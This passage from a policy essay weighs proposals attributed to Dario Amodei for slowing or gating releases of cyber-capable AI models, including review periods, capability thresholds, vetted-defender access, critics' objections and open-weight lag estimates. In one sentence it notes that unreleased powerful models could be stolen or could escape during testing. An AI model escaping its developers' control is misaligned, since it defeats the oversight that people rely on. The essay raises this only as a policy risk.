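The rule might slow later releases. Anthropic's four Mythos releases in 2026 came 63, 84 and 69 days apart, so a wait of 60 to 90 days is about as long as the usual gap between them. Anthropic could then make little use of each model in building the next unless it released less often. However, some of those updates may have been too small for the rule to cover, and Anthropic could have kept using older models for the research. Nobody has measured how much the rule would slow the next cyber model.

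Another of Amodei's principles could affect release dates more directly. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* explains that regulators could block a model that passed a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety. A qualified agency would set the thresholds, for which he gave no figures. He named CAISSI as a possible agency, but it would need a permanent leader and more independence before many people trusted it with such decisions.

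A simpler law aimed at the defenders' window could delay only the general release of models whose cyber capabilities exceed a set threshold, while vetted defenders use them under supervision. Observer's *Dario Amodei Wants to Pace A.I* (2026) argues for a broader version, in which labs keep developing at full speed but test each model thoroughly before offering it widely, as drug companies do. This protects the public from a bad release but leaves labs holding more powerful unreleased models, which could be stolen or escape during tests.

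### Objections to compulsory rules

Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted that the June proposal would revive accusations that Anthropic would benefit from the rules it wants. Some details of the proposal count against this charge. Amodei would exempt smaller companies, let states pass stricter laws, and allow people to sue a company that had followed the federal rules. A company seeking protection from competition and lawsuits would be unlikely to ask for the last two. Still, a startup close to the frontier would find compulsory tests harder to afford.

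According to Freedom Bunker, the founder Brivael Le Pogam complained that Amodei's November essay discussed controlling AI at length but not controlling the officials who could switch it off. The June essay does include safeguards against political abuse, although broad promises of fairness would need to be backed by courts, deadlines and published reasons. Refusing to pass a law wouldn't avoid the danger, since Lutnick shut down two models without a new one. A statute could make such decisions easier to challenge.

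Other critics think the proposals are too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban superintelligent AI permanently. More relevant to cyber models, Mowshowitz argues that the major labs already test their models, so compulsory tests would change little unless a bad result had consequences. He doubts that anyone has explained how to ensure those consequences. A regulator could start by publishing, before it tests a model, what result would block the release.

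Compulsory tests could also delay defenders' access to new models. If a 30-day review kept everyone from using a model, and an open-weight equivalent arrived four to seven months after the model was ready, the review would take up between a seventh and a quarter of the time defenders had to prepare. Regulators could avoid this by letting vetted defenders use the model from the start of the review. Those defenders would get it 30 days before the public, though anyone who failed the vetting would wait longer.

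The US government can't recall an open-weight model that a foreign company has published. Commerce's order kept foreigners from using Fable 5, but they could still use Kimi K2.7, which was able to find the same flaws when Anthropic tested it. Amodei proposes pairing domestic rules with tighter controls on exports of AI chips and on China's remote access to data centres. Those measures might slow development of the next Chinese model, but they wouldn't stop attackers from using one they already have. Observer reports that China suspects the calls for a slowdown are partly a coordinated attempt to stop it from catching up, which could make cooperation harder.

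Amodei also argues that the American lead leaves room for caution. He puts the lead at no more than 6 to 12 months in most cases, while UK AISI estimated that open-weight models lag by 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks. A 90-day delay before public release is shorter than either estimate. If the delay lasted longer than the lag, attackers could download a comparable model while ordinary programmers and unvetted defenders were still waiting for the American one.
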